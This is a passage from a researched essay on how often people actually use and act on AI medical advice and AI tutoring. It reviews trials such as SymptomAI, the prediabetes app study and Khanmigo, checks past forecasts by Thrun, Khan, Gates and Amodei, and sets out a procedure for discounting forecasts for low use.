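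The trial also suggests that companies can't find this problem with their usual tests. When the researchers had a second AI model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Scenario by scenario, the simulated patients' scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real people's scores, and their scores for choosing the level of care predicted real people's scores only weakly.

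### Newer models and better questions

The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and today's models are far stronger. Nobody seems to have repeated it with members of the public and 2026 models, so we don't know how much of the gap remains. But there is newer evidence about one part of the problem, getting the facts from the user.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of a Google chatbot on 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own real symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before offering a diagnosis, asking, for example, when the problem began and what made it worse. Some users later reported a clinician's diagnosis, which the researchers compared with the chatbot's five best guesses. The versions that interviewed users were on average 28% more accurate than the user-led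 one, and their guesses included the reported diagnosis in 72% to 78% of cases. Accuracy was similar whether the chatbot used a doctor's standard questions or chose its own.

The chatbot, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, also did better than clinicians who read the same transcripts, though the clinicians couldn't ask the users questions. Only 1,228 users, about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and they may have had clearer illnesses than people who never got one. Accuracy was nearly as high, at 72.6%, in a separate group of 1,509 Americans from a general survey panel.

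So a chatbot that asks questions can recover much of what users leave out. This fits the randomized trial by Kopka and colleagues, in which laypeople chose the right level of care more often after using a symptom checker, which always asks its own questions. But *SymptomAI* did not measure the larger loss in the British trial, because it scored the chatbot's list and not what users concluded from it.

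Structure helped again in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026). In the study, 802 American adults used either a plain chatbot or one built on the same model to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. The specialized version collected the medical background, explained what to expect and drew up questions for the doctor. Users preferred it, and so did clinicians who didn't know which version they were judging. But the users' ratings had no significant correlation with the clinicians', which is a reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign of good advice. The study stopped before the appointment, so we don't know whether anyone asked the questions.

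It is also unclear how well the newest products judge urgency. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for medical chatbots, cites research by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overrated 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Some of these errors may come from how researchers ask the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models from early 2026. They were right 63.6% of the time when they had to pick one letter from a list and couldn't ask for more information, and 70.1% of the time when the message read like one from a patient. Among them, GPT-5.3 Instant improved from 72.9% to 81.5%.

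Neither of these tests involved patients, and a correct reply can still fail a patient. In one *CARE-Bench* example, a dizzy user needed to answer one specific question. The chatbot asked it, but at the very end of a long reply, where someone who is dizzy could easily miss it.

### Three-quarters said they followed the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested how many people act on AI advice once they receive it. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They asked 2,302 people in Britain to pick a personal problem involving health, careers or relationships. Most participants discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a randomly chosen control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem reported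 following the advice.

The 75.6% is very high compared with anything else in the record of free knowledge, but it includes everyone who would have done the same thing without the chatbot. A man who spends 20 minutes discussing his career has probably already thought about updating his résumé. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the farming result, which counted only extra purchases compared with farmers who got no messages. By that measure, text messages got two more farmers in a hundred to follow the recommendations.

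The control group gives some idea of how much to discount the 75.6% figure. People in that group talked with the chatbot about hobbies, but they received advice too, and 59.5% said they had followed it. Some surely did, since trying a new recipe is pleasant. Others may have misremembered, or said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. The difference between the groups, 16 percentage points, is a more cautious figure, but it doesn't measure the effect of advice on behavior either, because it compares following one kind of advice with following another.

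Nobody checked what the participants did. Self-reports are usually too high, as the farmers' were when researchers compared them with sales records. Participants could also say yes after taking up only one small suggestion out of several. There is even less evidence on symptom advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that the studies mostly measure what people intend to do. In experiments, people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's.

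In the British trial, people who found the advice surprising were more likely to follow it. This is only a correlation, but it fits the evidence that information changes behavior mostly when it tells people something they didn't know. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, a small gain for a feature that companies advertise heavily. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a model every day for five days. Repeated use changed how competent and useful the AI seemed more than personal details did.

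People did not become noticeably more careful as the stakes rose. They followed advice that the researchers rated as high-stakes in more than 60% of cases, and even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested. This is risky when the advice is harmful. Luettgau and colleagues found potential harm in only 0.09% of the model's messages, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. At that rate, a chatbot with a billion users would show such messages to roughly ten million people, although most of them would presumably ignore the message or come to no harm.

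### Doctor visits made and skipped

For medical questions, the most important action is often seeing a doctor. In KFF's early 2026 survey, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider (margin of error ±6 percentage points). Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional (±8 points).

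These figures aren't adherence rates, because KFF didn't ask whether the AI had recommended a visit, and many questions don't need one. The 58% also doesn't show that AI sent anyone to a doctor. For 28% of users, a major reason for using AI was that their test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a provider, so they were already in a doctor's care.

The figures for young adults are more worrying. Of those aged 18 to 29, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had used it without following up, so well over half of the young users saw nobody. Young users were also much more likely than users over 50 to say they turned to AI because they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment (38% against 6%). Some of them probably didn't go on to see a doctor because they had no doctor to see.

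In a late-2025 Gallup poll, 14% of recent users of AI for health said its advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, project this to about 14 million adults. That total is hard to reconcile with their finding that a quarter of adults have used AI for health, since 14% of that group would be closer to nine million, so the percentage is safer to use.

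A skipped visit is a loss only if the person needed it. England's planners wanted NHS Direct to keep people with minor complaints at home, and 19% of the recent users in the Gallup poll said that AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. But participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, with or without a model's help. If real patients do the same, some of the 14% stayed home when they should have gone, though a poll can't measure how many.

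The same poll shows that people act on AI advice without firmly trusting it. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted its accuracy, and a third distrusted it. Still, 46% said it had made them more confident in talking to a provider, which helps if they ask better questions as a result, though misplaced confidence can be a nuisance.

### Advice that people followed without feeling better

The British trial by Luettgau and colleagues also tested whether the advice improved people's well-being. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety and life satisfaction into one score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later the groups did not differ, and the margin of error allows for only a very small benefit.

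People who said they had followed the chatbot's advice improved more than people who hadn't, but this link was just as strong among those who had talked about hobbies, so the problem-solving advice can't have caused it. More likely, people who are ready to change something in their lives both act on suggestions and feel better for other reasons, or people who like to please researchers say yes to both questions. A company with only its own users to study couldn't make this check and might well publish the result. Randomizing helps prevent this mistake, as it did in the study of the Illinois wellness program, where participants were already healthier before it began.

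This trial is not enough to conclude that personal advice from AI is useless. The participants came from the general public, mostly had ordinary problems, and had only one 20-minute chat. The control group may have benefited too, since a pleasant conversation about gardening can do some good, and the trial had no group that talked to nobody. General well-being is also a blunt measure, because someone who gets a mole checked on the chatbot's advice may be no happier three weeks later but much better off in ten years.

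Still, forecasters often assume that people who follow advice will benefit from it. In this trial, a large majority of participants said they followed the advice, but their lives did not measurably improve.

### An app in place of a coach

Prediabetes is a clearer test, because the right advice is well established and researchers can measure the result with a scale and a blood test. Almost 98 million American adults have prediabetes, which is blood sugar above normal but below the level of diabetes. People who complete a prevention program with human coaches, who help them eat better and exercise, are 58% less likely to develop diabetes, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025).

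Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomly referred 368 volunteers to a year with either remote human coaches or an app called Sweetch. The app comes with a digital scale, tracks weight and activity, and sends notifications that an algorithm adjusts based on the user's past responses. It is not a chatbot. After the referral, the researchers left people alone, as a busy clinic would. Participants met the trial's benchmark if they lost at least 5% of their weight, lost 4% and exercised for 150 minutes a week, or lowered their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, by at least 0.2 percentage points. The table adds separate results from *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review of such programs.

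| Result | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 183 | 185 |
| Started the program | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the benchmark after 12 months | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points | 26.9% | 26.9% |

The last row covers only the 130 people in each group whose HbA1c was in the prediabetes range at the start.

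The app kept far more people going than any free course did, without anyone calling them. A third of the people referred met the benchmark, counting those who never opened the app. The app could plausibly have been at most about eight percentage points worse than the human program, so if the human program works, the app does too, to within that margin.

The Sweetch trial had no group without a program, so its equal results could mean that both programs helped or that neither did. An earlier trial compared another automated program, Alive-PD, with usual care. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* reports that HbA1c fell by 0.26 points over six months in the group that used the program and by 0.18 in the group that didn't. The program helped, and its users also lost more weight. But the average drop with usual care alone was close to the 0.2 points that counted as success in the Sweetch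 trial, so many of the people who met that benchmark might have met it without a program.

The app's higher completion rate did not lead to better results, which is also surprising. If only people who completed a program benefited from it, about 50% of those who completed the app's program met the benchmark, compared with 63% of those who completed the coaches'. Coaching may do more for each person who sticks with it. The additional people who stayed with the app may also have gained little, or completing a year with an app may require less effort than completing a year of group sessions. A forecaster who saw the completion rates first would have expected the app to produce better results.

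Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, looked at how 151 of the app's participants used it. The median person opened it on 98 days out of about 330, and use declined over the year. The third who used it most, on more than 175 days, had 2.6 times the odds of meeting the benchmark compared with the third who used it least. The researchers could not detect any advantage for the middle third over the lightest users. They point out that this doesn't prove that use caused the improvement, because people who are losing weight may open the app more often to see their progress.

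The heaviest participants used the app less, just as the weakest readers had used the AI reading tutor less. Older people used it more than younger ones, contrary to a common assumption about health apps. Of those who answered a question about what had helped, half named the digital scale and 47% the weight tracking, but only 29% named the notifications, the part that relied on AI. In the Tennessee schools, too, Khan Academy's exercises probably did more than its tutor. In an April 2026 talk, summarized in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds April 3, 2026* (2026), Mathioudakis reported that participants with the app were also less likely than those with coaches to say they preferred their own program.

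All of these people had volunteered, and nearly two-thirds of the app users in Lalani and colleagues' study had a university degree. Nationally, fewer than 1% of eligible adults take part in any diabetes prevention program, even though digital ones have been available for years. An app that does as well as a coach won't prevent many cases of diabetes unless it also reaches people who wouldn't seek it out.

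### Why some programs changed health

The strongest result for AI advice comes from a very small trial. Nayak and colleagues (2023) studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start insulin or change their dose. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of AI trials, reports that patients who adjusted their dose with the help of an AI system reached the best dose in 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose clinicians adjusted it in the usual way. Blood sugar was under control in 81.3% of the AI group and 25.0% of the other. Because the trial was so small, the difference will probably shrink in a bigger one, but it is unlikely to disappear.

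The insulin system and the prediabetes programs share several features that a single chat with GPT-4o lacks. Their users had a diagnosis and therefore something definite to gain. The program set the next step, so users didn't have to think of questions. Contact went on for weeks or months, past the point where researchers saw the effects of text messages and persuasive conversations fade. A clinic was also involved, and it could supply the insulin, take the blood test or notice that something was wrong. The Portuguese study of Ada, with its booking links, suggests that involving a clinic matters even for a single decision.

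We can't tell from these trials which features made the successful programs work, because those programs had all of them. The features also aren't sufficient. Patients in the MoodGYM trial also had a diagnosis, a fixed program, regular phone calls and a family doctor, and most of them still hardly used the program.

The most plausible difference is how much effort each contact takes. Stepping on a scale takes a few seconds, and a patient on insulin has to inject it anyway, so the AI only changes the dose. An online therapy session requires someone with little energy to sit down and concentrate. General chatbots take little effort for a single question, which is part of why so many people use them. But to manage a long illness with one, a patient has to remember to come back every week, describe what has changed and decide what to ask.

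## What forecasters of AI tutoring and medical advice assumed

Few of the people who predicted that free expertise would change lives also predicted how often people would return to it. A complete forecast about a free tool covers how many people will use it, how much they will use it, how it will affect them, which outcome should change, and by when. A forecaster who leaves out the first two describes only what the tool can do for someone who uses it as intended. Even if that description is correct, a school district can't use it to predict its average score.

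Most of the well-known forecasts come from talks, interviews and essays, where readers shouldn't expect detailed statistics, but people spent money because of them. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford professor and robotics pioneer, helped convince investors, governments and colleges to put millions into MOOCs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Online Education Pioneer Boots Up a Jobs Program for the Tech Industry*.

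### The forecasts of 2012

In 2011 Thrun put his introductory artificial intelligence course online, and about 160,000 people signed up. He then co-founded Udacity to offer more such courses. *The Way of the Future* (Ladner, 2012) quotes the forecast he gave Wired magazine in March 2012. Thrun imagined that within ten years job applicants would be boasting of their Udacity degrees. He also imagined that within 50 years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education, and that Udacity might be one of them.

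Thrun gave two dates and a claim that could be checked, but he did not estimate how many students would finish. Udacity's completion rates were as low as 2%, and those who finished were mostly motivated students whom ordinary universities already served well. MIT Technology Review's *Sebastian Thrun on the Future of Learning* (2013) discusses how San Jose State University offered some of the courses for credit, then suspended them over low pass rates. The National Association of Scholars' *MOOC Course Correction* quotes Thrun as saying, "We have a lousy product."

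His ten-year forecast came due in 2022 and was partly right, though not in the way he meant. Udacity had turned to "nanodegrees", short vocational programs designed with employers such as Amazon. About 3,000 people graduated in the first two years or so, and around 900 found related jobs, so some applicants could mention a Udacity degree. Most of these students paid $199 a month and got half of it back if they finished within a year. Udacity had added a fee, a deadline and a reason to finish, which the free courses had mostly lacked.

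Coursera co-founder Koller (2012) was more careful. In her TED talk *What we're learning from online education*, she said that free courses from top universities would help anyone "with the ability and the motivation" to gain the skills for a better life. Taken literally, her promise leaves out everyone who lacks the motivation, but she did not estimate how many people that was, and most of her evidence was about registrations.

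In her talk, she compared her co-founder Andrew Ng's machine learning class at Stanford with its online version. He taught 400 students at a time on campus, and 100,000 people registered online, so he would have needed 250 years to reach as many at Stanford. In the Harvard and MIT courses, fewer than two registrations in a hundred led to a pass. At that rate, Ng's online class would have produced at most 2,000 passes, or five years' worth of Stanford classes, which is still a remarkable result for one course but a fiftieth of the figure in the talk.

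Koller's totals also give a rough measure of how much video people watched. Coursera had 1.5 million enrollments and 14 million video views, or about nine videos per enrollment. At eight to 12 minutes each, that is roughly an hour and a half. The figure for courses already under way was higher, because the total included enrollments in courses that had not started yet.

When Elon University surveyed experts about how higher education would change by 2020, some expected online courses to replace campus teaching at many institutions. Others feared that only the rich would still be able to afford face-to-face classes. Neither had happened by 2020, except briefly when the pandemic closed campuses.

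The founders of MOOCs argued, reasonably, that reaching millions of people takes time. Anant Agarwal, the head of edX, said in Harvard Magazine's 2019 article *Will future online education become limited to professional degrees?* that edX had served 20 million learners, that another 20 million had used its free software elsewhere, and that seven years was too short to judge. He also cited a survey in which 90% of learners in its certificate programs reported a career advance. But these learners had chosen a career program and answered a survey about it, so the figure can't show what the program did for them. Bharat Anand, who oversaw Harvard's online courses, was also optimistic about online learning, but he said that simply supplying more, better or free content would not transform outcomes.

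### Bloom's two sigma

Koller also gave a figure for what technology might achieve, two standard deviations, and Khan later used it too. It comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation), a 1984 paper by the educational researcher Benjamin Bloom.

Bloom compared students who had ordinary lessons, students who had to master each topic before moving on to the next, and students who had a tutor. The average student in the mastery class scored one standard deviation higher than the average student in ordinary lessons, and the average tutored student scored two standard deviations higher than that same baseline. A gain of two standard deviations takes an average student from the 50th percentile to the 98th.

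Bloom presented this as a problem because no society can afford a human tutor for every child. He wanted researchers to find ways of teaching groups that worked as well as tutoring. Koller suggested that a computer or a smartphone might do it, since society can afford one for each student and a computer can replay the same video any number of times.

The evidence for Bloom's two-sigma gain was thin. It came mainly from the doctoral research of two of his students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who taught children probability or mapmaking for about three weeks and then tested them on what they had just studied. Gains on such narrow tests are usually much larger than gains on broad end-of-year exams. The tutored students also took the same kind of quizzes, with feedback and corrections, as the mastery class, so tutoring alone may account for only about half of the gain.

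Later reviews found much smaller effects. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) combined 96 randomized trials and found an average gain of 0.37 SD, enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) reviewed 265 trials. In the trials most like a large American program that aims to raise standardized test scores, the effect was a third to a half as large as in the full set, mainly because effects shrank as programs grew.

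These gains are still large by the standards of education, and one review supports the idea that software can match human tutors. VanLehn (2011) compared human tutoring with computer programs that guide students through each step of a problem. Students with a human tutor did 0.79 SD better than students without tutoring, and students with the software did 0.76 SD better. The programs predate today's chatbots, which can discuss almost any mistake.

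But a human tutor also largely ensures that the child uses the teaching, by arriving at an agreed time and noticing when the child stops paying attention. The children in Bloom's studies had scheduled lessons, so the two sigmas describe students who almost all started the tutoring and received nearly all of it. A forecaster who applies the number to a free website assumes both that software can teach as well as a person and that children will use it as they would attend a lesson. VanLehn's review supports only the first assumption.

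### Khan's prediction and his verdict

In a 2023 TED talk, Sal Khan said that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen," with an excellent AI tutor for every student on the planet and an AI assistant for every teacher. Khan Academy's *Sal Khan's 2023 TED Talk* explains Bloom's two-sigma finding on tutoring and the cost that had kept tutoring out of reach, then says that AI could provide it economically to students around the world. Khan suggested that AI could eventually turn an average student into an outstanding one.

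Khan argued that tutoring works, that it is scarce because it is expensive, and that AI makes it cheap. The argument omits whether students would use it. He gave no date for the gains and no estimate of how many students would ask for help.

In April 2026, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan told Chalkbeat that "for a lot of students, it was a non-event," because they hardly used Khanmigo. In the story, which WSB-TV reprinted as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he said that if he sat at the back of a class and waited for students to ask for help, some would, but most would not. He now calls AI part of the solution and says the biggest lever is investing in "human systems". Kristen DiCerbo, the organization's chief learning officer, had hoped that AI would adapt teaching to each student, but she said she was not seeing a revolution so far.

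Khan had also made more precise forecasts, which Meyer collected in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*. Khan predicted that tools like Khanmigo would remove 90% of teachers' administrative work by the end of 2024. A year later he moved the date to 2034. Khan Academy also projected one to two million Khanmigo users within a year, and a month later it cut the projection to between 500,000 and one million.

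Meyer is a longtime critic of education technology, and his claim that Khanmigo has "died" is rhetorical, since Khan Academy has just rebuilt its site around it. DiCerbo said that students aren't great at asking questions, but Meyer thinks it more likely that chatbots aren't very good at inviting or answering them. He points out that small children ask questions all the time.

The classroom evidence partly supports each of them. A geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo early said it frustrated students because it sometimes made mistakes but would not give away answers, which is a fault in the product. She also said that students who haven't engaged enough to know what they are looking for don't get much from it. Even a flawless chatbot would struggle with that if it waited for questions. The school's superintendent said students had become much better at asking questions. Design clearly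 matters too, since students used NUMI's tutor, which started by itself after a student made a mistake, far more than Khanmigo.

### Free advice and free tutoring

In early 2025, Bill Gates said on American television that great doctors and teachers are rare, but that great medical advice and tutoring would become free and commonplace over the next decade (Business Today, *Age of free intelligence is arriving fast*, 2025). He added that this solves specific problems such as the shortage of doctors and mental health professionals (Grabien, *Bill Gates*, partial transcript).

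The first part is a forecast of access, and it may come true well before 2035. Anyone with a phone can already ask a chatbot about a symptom, although free accounts don't always get the best models. The second part requires much more than advice, because a shortage of doctors is also a shortage of people who can examine a patient, prescribe a drug and notice when she has stopped taking it. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public who used AI models did no better than people without them, even though the models did well on their own.

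Gates had been more specific in a 2023 essay. NDTV reported that he expected AI to transform education within five to ten years by tailoring content to each student. In health, he thought AI would matter most in poor countries, where many people never see a doctor, because it would make the health workers they do see more productive. This avoids one of the weak links, since patients don't have to choose to use the AI, but the forecast still depends on whether health workers use it and whether patients follow the workers' advice.

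Gates has since become more worried. In an August 2026 essay, he warned that AI could lead people to learn less, according to Education Week's *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026). He still thinks AI can free teachers to work with students one on one or in small groups. His newer view improves on the earlier forecasts because it allows for harm, a possibility supported by the trials in which students copied from GPT-4 or earned lower grades with an AI tutor.

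Institutions have mostly described what the tools can do or what they themselves hope to achieve. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that children would have virtual tutors for any subject, in any language and at their own pace. The Gates Foundation's *AI for Good*, which quotes the foundation's 2026 annual letter, promises that the foundation will do all it can to make the benefits of AI reach people who are often left behind. This is an aim, so nobody can check it as a forecast.

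In January 2025, World Bank staff described the gain from the after-school program in Nigeria as nearly two years of typical learning in six weeks. They were reporting a result, but readers can easily take it as a prediction for other schools. The gain was about 0.3 SD, so the comparison implies that a typical year of school adds only about 0.15 SD. In a country where pupils learn more each year, the same gain would equal fewer years. The result also comes from students who had volunteered.

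### Amodei on people who opt out

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the most ambitious of these forecasts, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), and gave the most thought to whether people would accept the benefits. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for weeks. He guesses that it could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

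He lists limits that more intelligence can't simply remove, including people's willingness to change their habits. He also raises the problem of persuading people to take effective treatments that they distrust. He guesses that perhaps 50% of the health benefits from AI would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. This figure works like the uptake term in the formula, but it covers whole countries.

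Amodei's forecast is mostly about new treatments, which makes it easier to defend than forecasts about advice. He argues that once a drug exists, people generally use it. He also favors technologies that require little effort from patients, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once, or no effort, such as altered mosquitoes that can't carry the disease.

Patients can count as using a treatment that has to be repeated and still skip it often. The American military officers with high blood pressure paid nothing for their medicine and still went without it on many days. Amodei suggests that AI could help patients stick to existing treatments and finds the idea of an AI coach very promising, but he doesn't estimate how many people would keep using one. In the prediabetes trial, the typical person opened the app on fewer than a third of days.

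Amodei's main worry is what he calls the "opt-out problem", in which some people refuse the benefits of AI, as some refuse vaccines. The people least able to make good decisions might reject the tools that would improve their decisions, and fall further behind. He suspects the problem will fade, because although protest against technology is popular, most people eventually adopt it when the choice is theirs.

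Amodei is probably right about adoption, since more than a billion people use chatbots. But outright refusal explains little of the gap between access and use. In Tennessee, 96% of the students sent Khanmigo at least one message, and the people who left MoodGYM after one session had agreed to try it. Weak readers used the reading tutor least, much as Amodei fears, but there is no sign that they objected to technology. He proposes improving people's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. That might persuade someone who distrusts a vaccine, but it would do little for someone who means to practice algebra and forgets.

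### Checking the forecasts against the chain

| Forecast | Uptake | Dose | Effect on users | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrun, 2012 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Udacity degrees on job applications; ten institutions left | 2022; 2062 |
| Koller, 2012 | Anyone with ability and motivation | Not given | Two sigmas, as a goal | Skills for a better life | Not given |
| Khan, 2023 talk | Every student | Not given | Two sigmas, from Bloom | Average students become outstanding | Not given |
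| Khan on teachers' work | Not given | Not given | 90% less administrative work | Teachers' time | End of 2024, later 2034 |
| Khan Academy on Khanmigo | One to two million users, then half that | Not given | Not given | Not given | Within a year |
| Gates, 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Free, commonplace advice and tutoring | About 2035 |
| Amodei, 2024 | Some people opt out; perhaps half the benefits reach the poorest countries | Not given | Cures and prevention of most diseases | Health and lifespan | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI |

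Koller and Amodei allow for low use, though neither estimates how many people will lack the motivation or opt out. Thrun did not allow for it, and neither did Khan in his 2023 talk, where he went straight from the idea of a tutor for every student to the learning gains. Gates's 2025 forecast is too vague to judge as a claim about health or learning, because advice can be free and common even if hardly anyone acts on it.

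The dose column is empty for every forecast, even though dose accounts for the largest losses in many of the records of free courses, online therapy and tutoring software. Only Khan's forecast about teachers' work and his organization's forecast about users gave both a number and an early date. Because they were specific, critics could see that the first had failed. Amodei's forecast will take longer to check. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, so his five to ten years would end in 2031 at the earliest.

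### How well experts predict behavior

To fill in the empty columns, forecasters would have to predict how people will behave, and a large experiment on exercise suggests that experts find this hard. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), by Katy Milkman and colleagues, describes 54 four-week programs that different teams of scientists designed to get people to go to the gym more often. The researchers tested the programs on 61,293 members of an American gym chain.

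Forty-five percent of the programs significantly raised weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one paid members a small bonus for coming back after missing a planned workout. Only 8% of the programs had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

The researchers also asked outsiders, including public health professors and professionals who apply behavioral science, to predict the results. The forecasts did not identify the programs that would work best and were far too optimistic on average. The forecasters knew each program's content, length and participants, which is more than anyone knows about a future AI tutor.

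Experts can predict simpler behavior well. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 experts to predict how well 15 incentives would get people to press keys on a computer. The average forecast was fairly accurate and beat nearly every individual expert's forecast. But the participants had already signed up for the task and finished it in minutes, so the experts had to predict only how hard people would work. With an AI tutor, they would also have to predict who starts using it and who is still using it months later.

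Kizilcec and colleagues also overestimated their own methods for keeping MOOC students enrolled, which did far less in a large trial than in earlier small ones. Both teams' results suggest forecasters should lower expert predictions about persistence, particularly when experts have seen the method work only in small trials.

### The forecasts that were too low

People expected too much of MOOCs and Khanmigo, but most forecasters have expected too little of AI progress itself. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected too little, and only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

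| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
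| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

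Some short-term forecasts were accurate, but the large errors were nearly all in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected 62% and the best model reached 82%.

Todd's first three rows cover what AI can do, and the next two cover how many people use it and how much customers pay. The last row comes closest to measuring a changed outcome, and most forecasters were right to expect little change there so soon. None of the rows is about learning or health, so a forecaster can accept Todd's evidence and still expect small average gains from AI tutors. Khan's error fits this pattern too, since students didn't ask the models for help even though the models got better at mathematics faster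 than almost anyone expected.

Todd's evidence counts against one kind of pessimism. Expecting AI advice to stay poor because GPT-4o made mistakes in 2024 repeats the error he describes, and so does forecasting that few people will try a chatbot. Revenue is a stronger sign of continued use than user numbers, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't use, although much of the revenue comes from companies buying help with work.

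Better models could also get people to use AI more, and the trials so far can't rule this out because they used older models. But that would be a change in behavior, and a forecaster who predicts test scores accurately may not predict behavior well. Forecasts have tended to be too low on capability and too high on persistence, so it makes sense to raise a typical forecast of what AI will be able to do and lower a typical forecast of how long people will keep using it.

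AI systems may eventually make these predictions better than people do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but lists conditional questions, about how one event would change the chance of another, among the remaining challenges. The effect of an AI tutor is a conditional question, because it compares a school's scores with the tutor and without it. Even after the scores come in, nobody can answer it without a comparison group.

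## How to discount a forecast for low use: two worked examples

The well-known forecasts mostly left out uptake and dose, but a forecaster can roughly estimate both from the records of courses, symptom checkers and school software. The resulting forecast will be a range, often a wide one, because no earlier tool matches a chatbot at every step. A school board can still compare a wide range with the price of the software, which it can't do with a promise to every student on the planet.

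### The procedure

1. Name the population, the outcome and the date.
2. Write down the effect on users, who measured it and on whom.
3. Choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases, for each step between access and outcome.
4. Multiply the steps as ranges instead of single numbers.
5. Subtract what people would have done without the tool.
6. Compare the result with a measured effect of the offer, if there is one.
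7. List the findings that would change the estimate.

A forecast gain can change severalfold depending on which students it is averaged over. The gain of about 0.08 SD from Khan Academy and Khanmigo in Tennessee is an average over students who had entered a remedial math program. If those students make up a fifth of a school and nobody else uses the software, the school's average rises by less than 0.02 SD.

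The third step uses several reference classes because one rarely fits the whole chain. Far more people open a chatbot than ever joined a free online course, but the share still practicing algebra with one in March may be similar to the share who kept using earlier school software.

The fifth step is easy to forget because a company's records contain only people who used its tool. *Scaling Nudges*, a 2025 paper on why small prompts do less at scale than researchers expected, looks at this kind of substitution and at how motivated people already were.

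### How much effects shrink outside academic trials

Effects measured in academic trials are often larger than those a routine program will achieve. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared academic and government trials of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. In published academic trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who took the intended action, such as getting a vaccine, by 8.7 percentage points. Two American "nudge units", which run such trials for government agencies, raised it by an average of 1.4 points across 126 trials and 23 million people.

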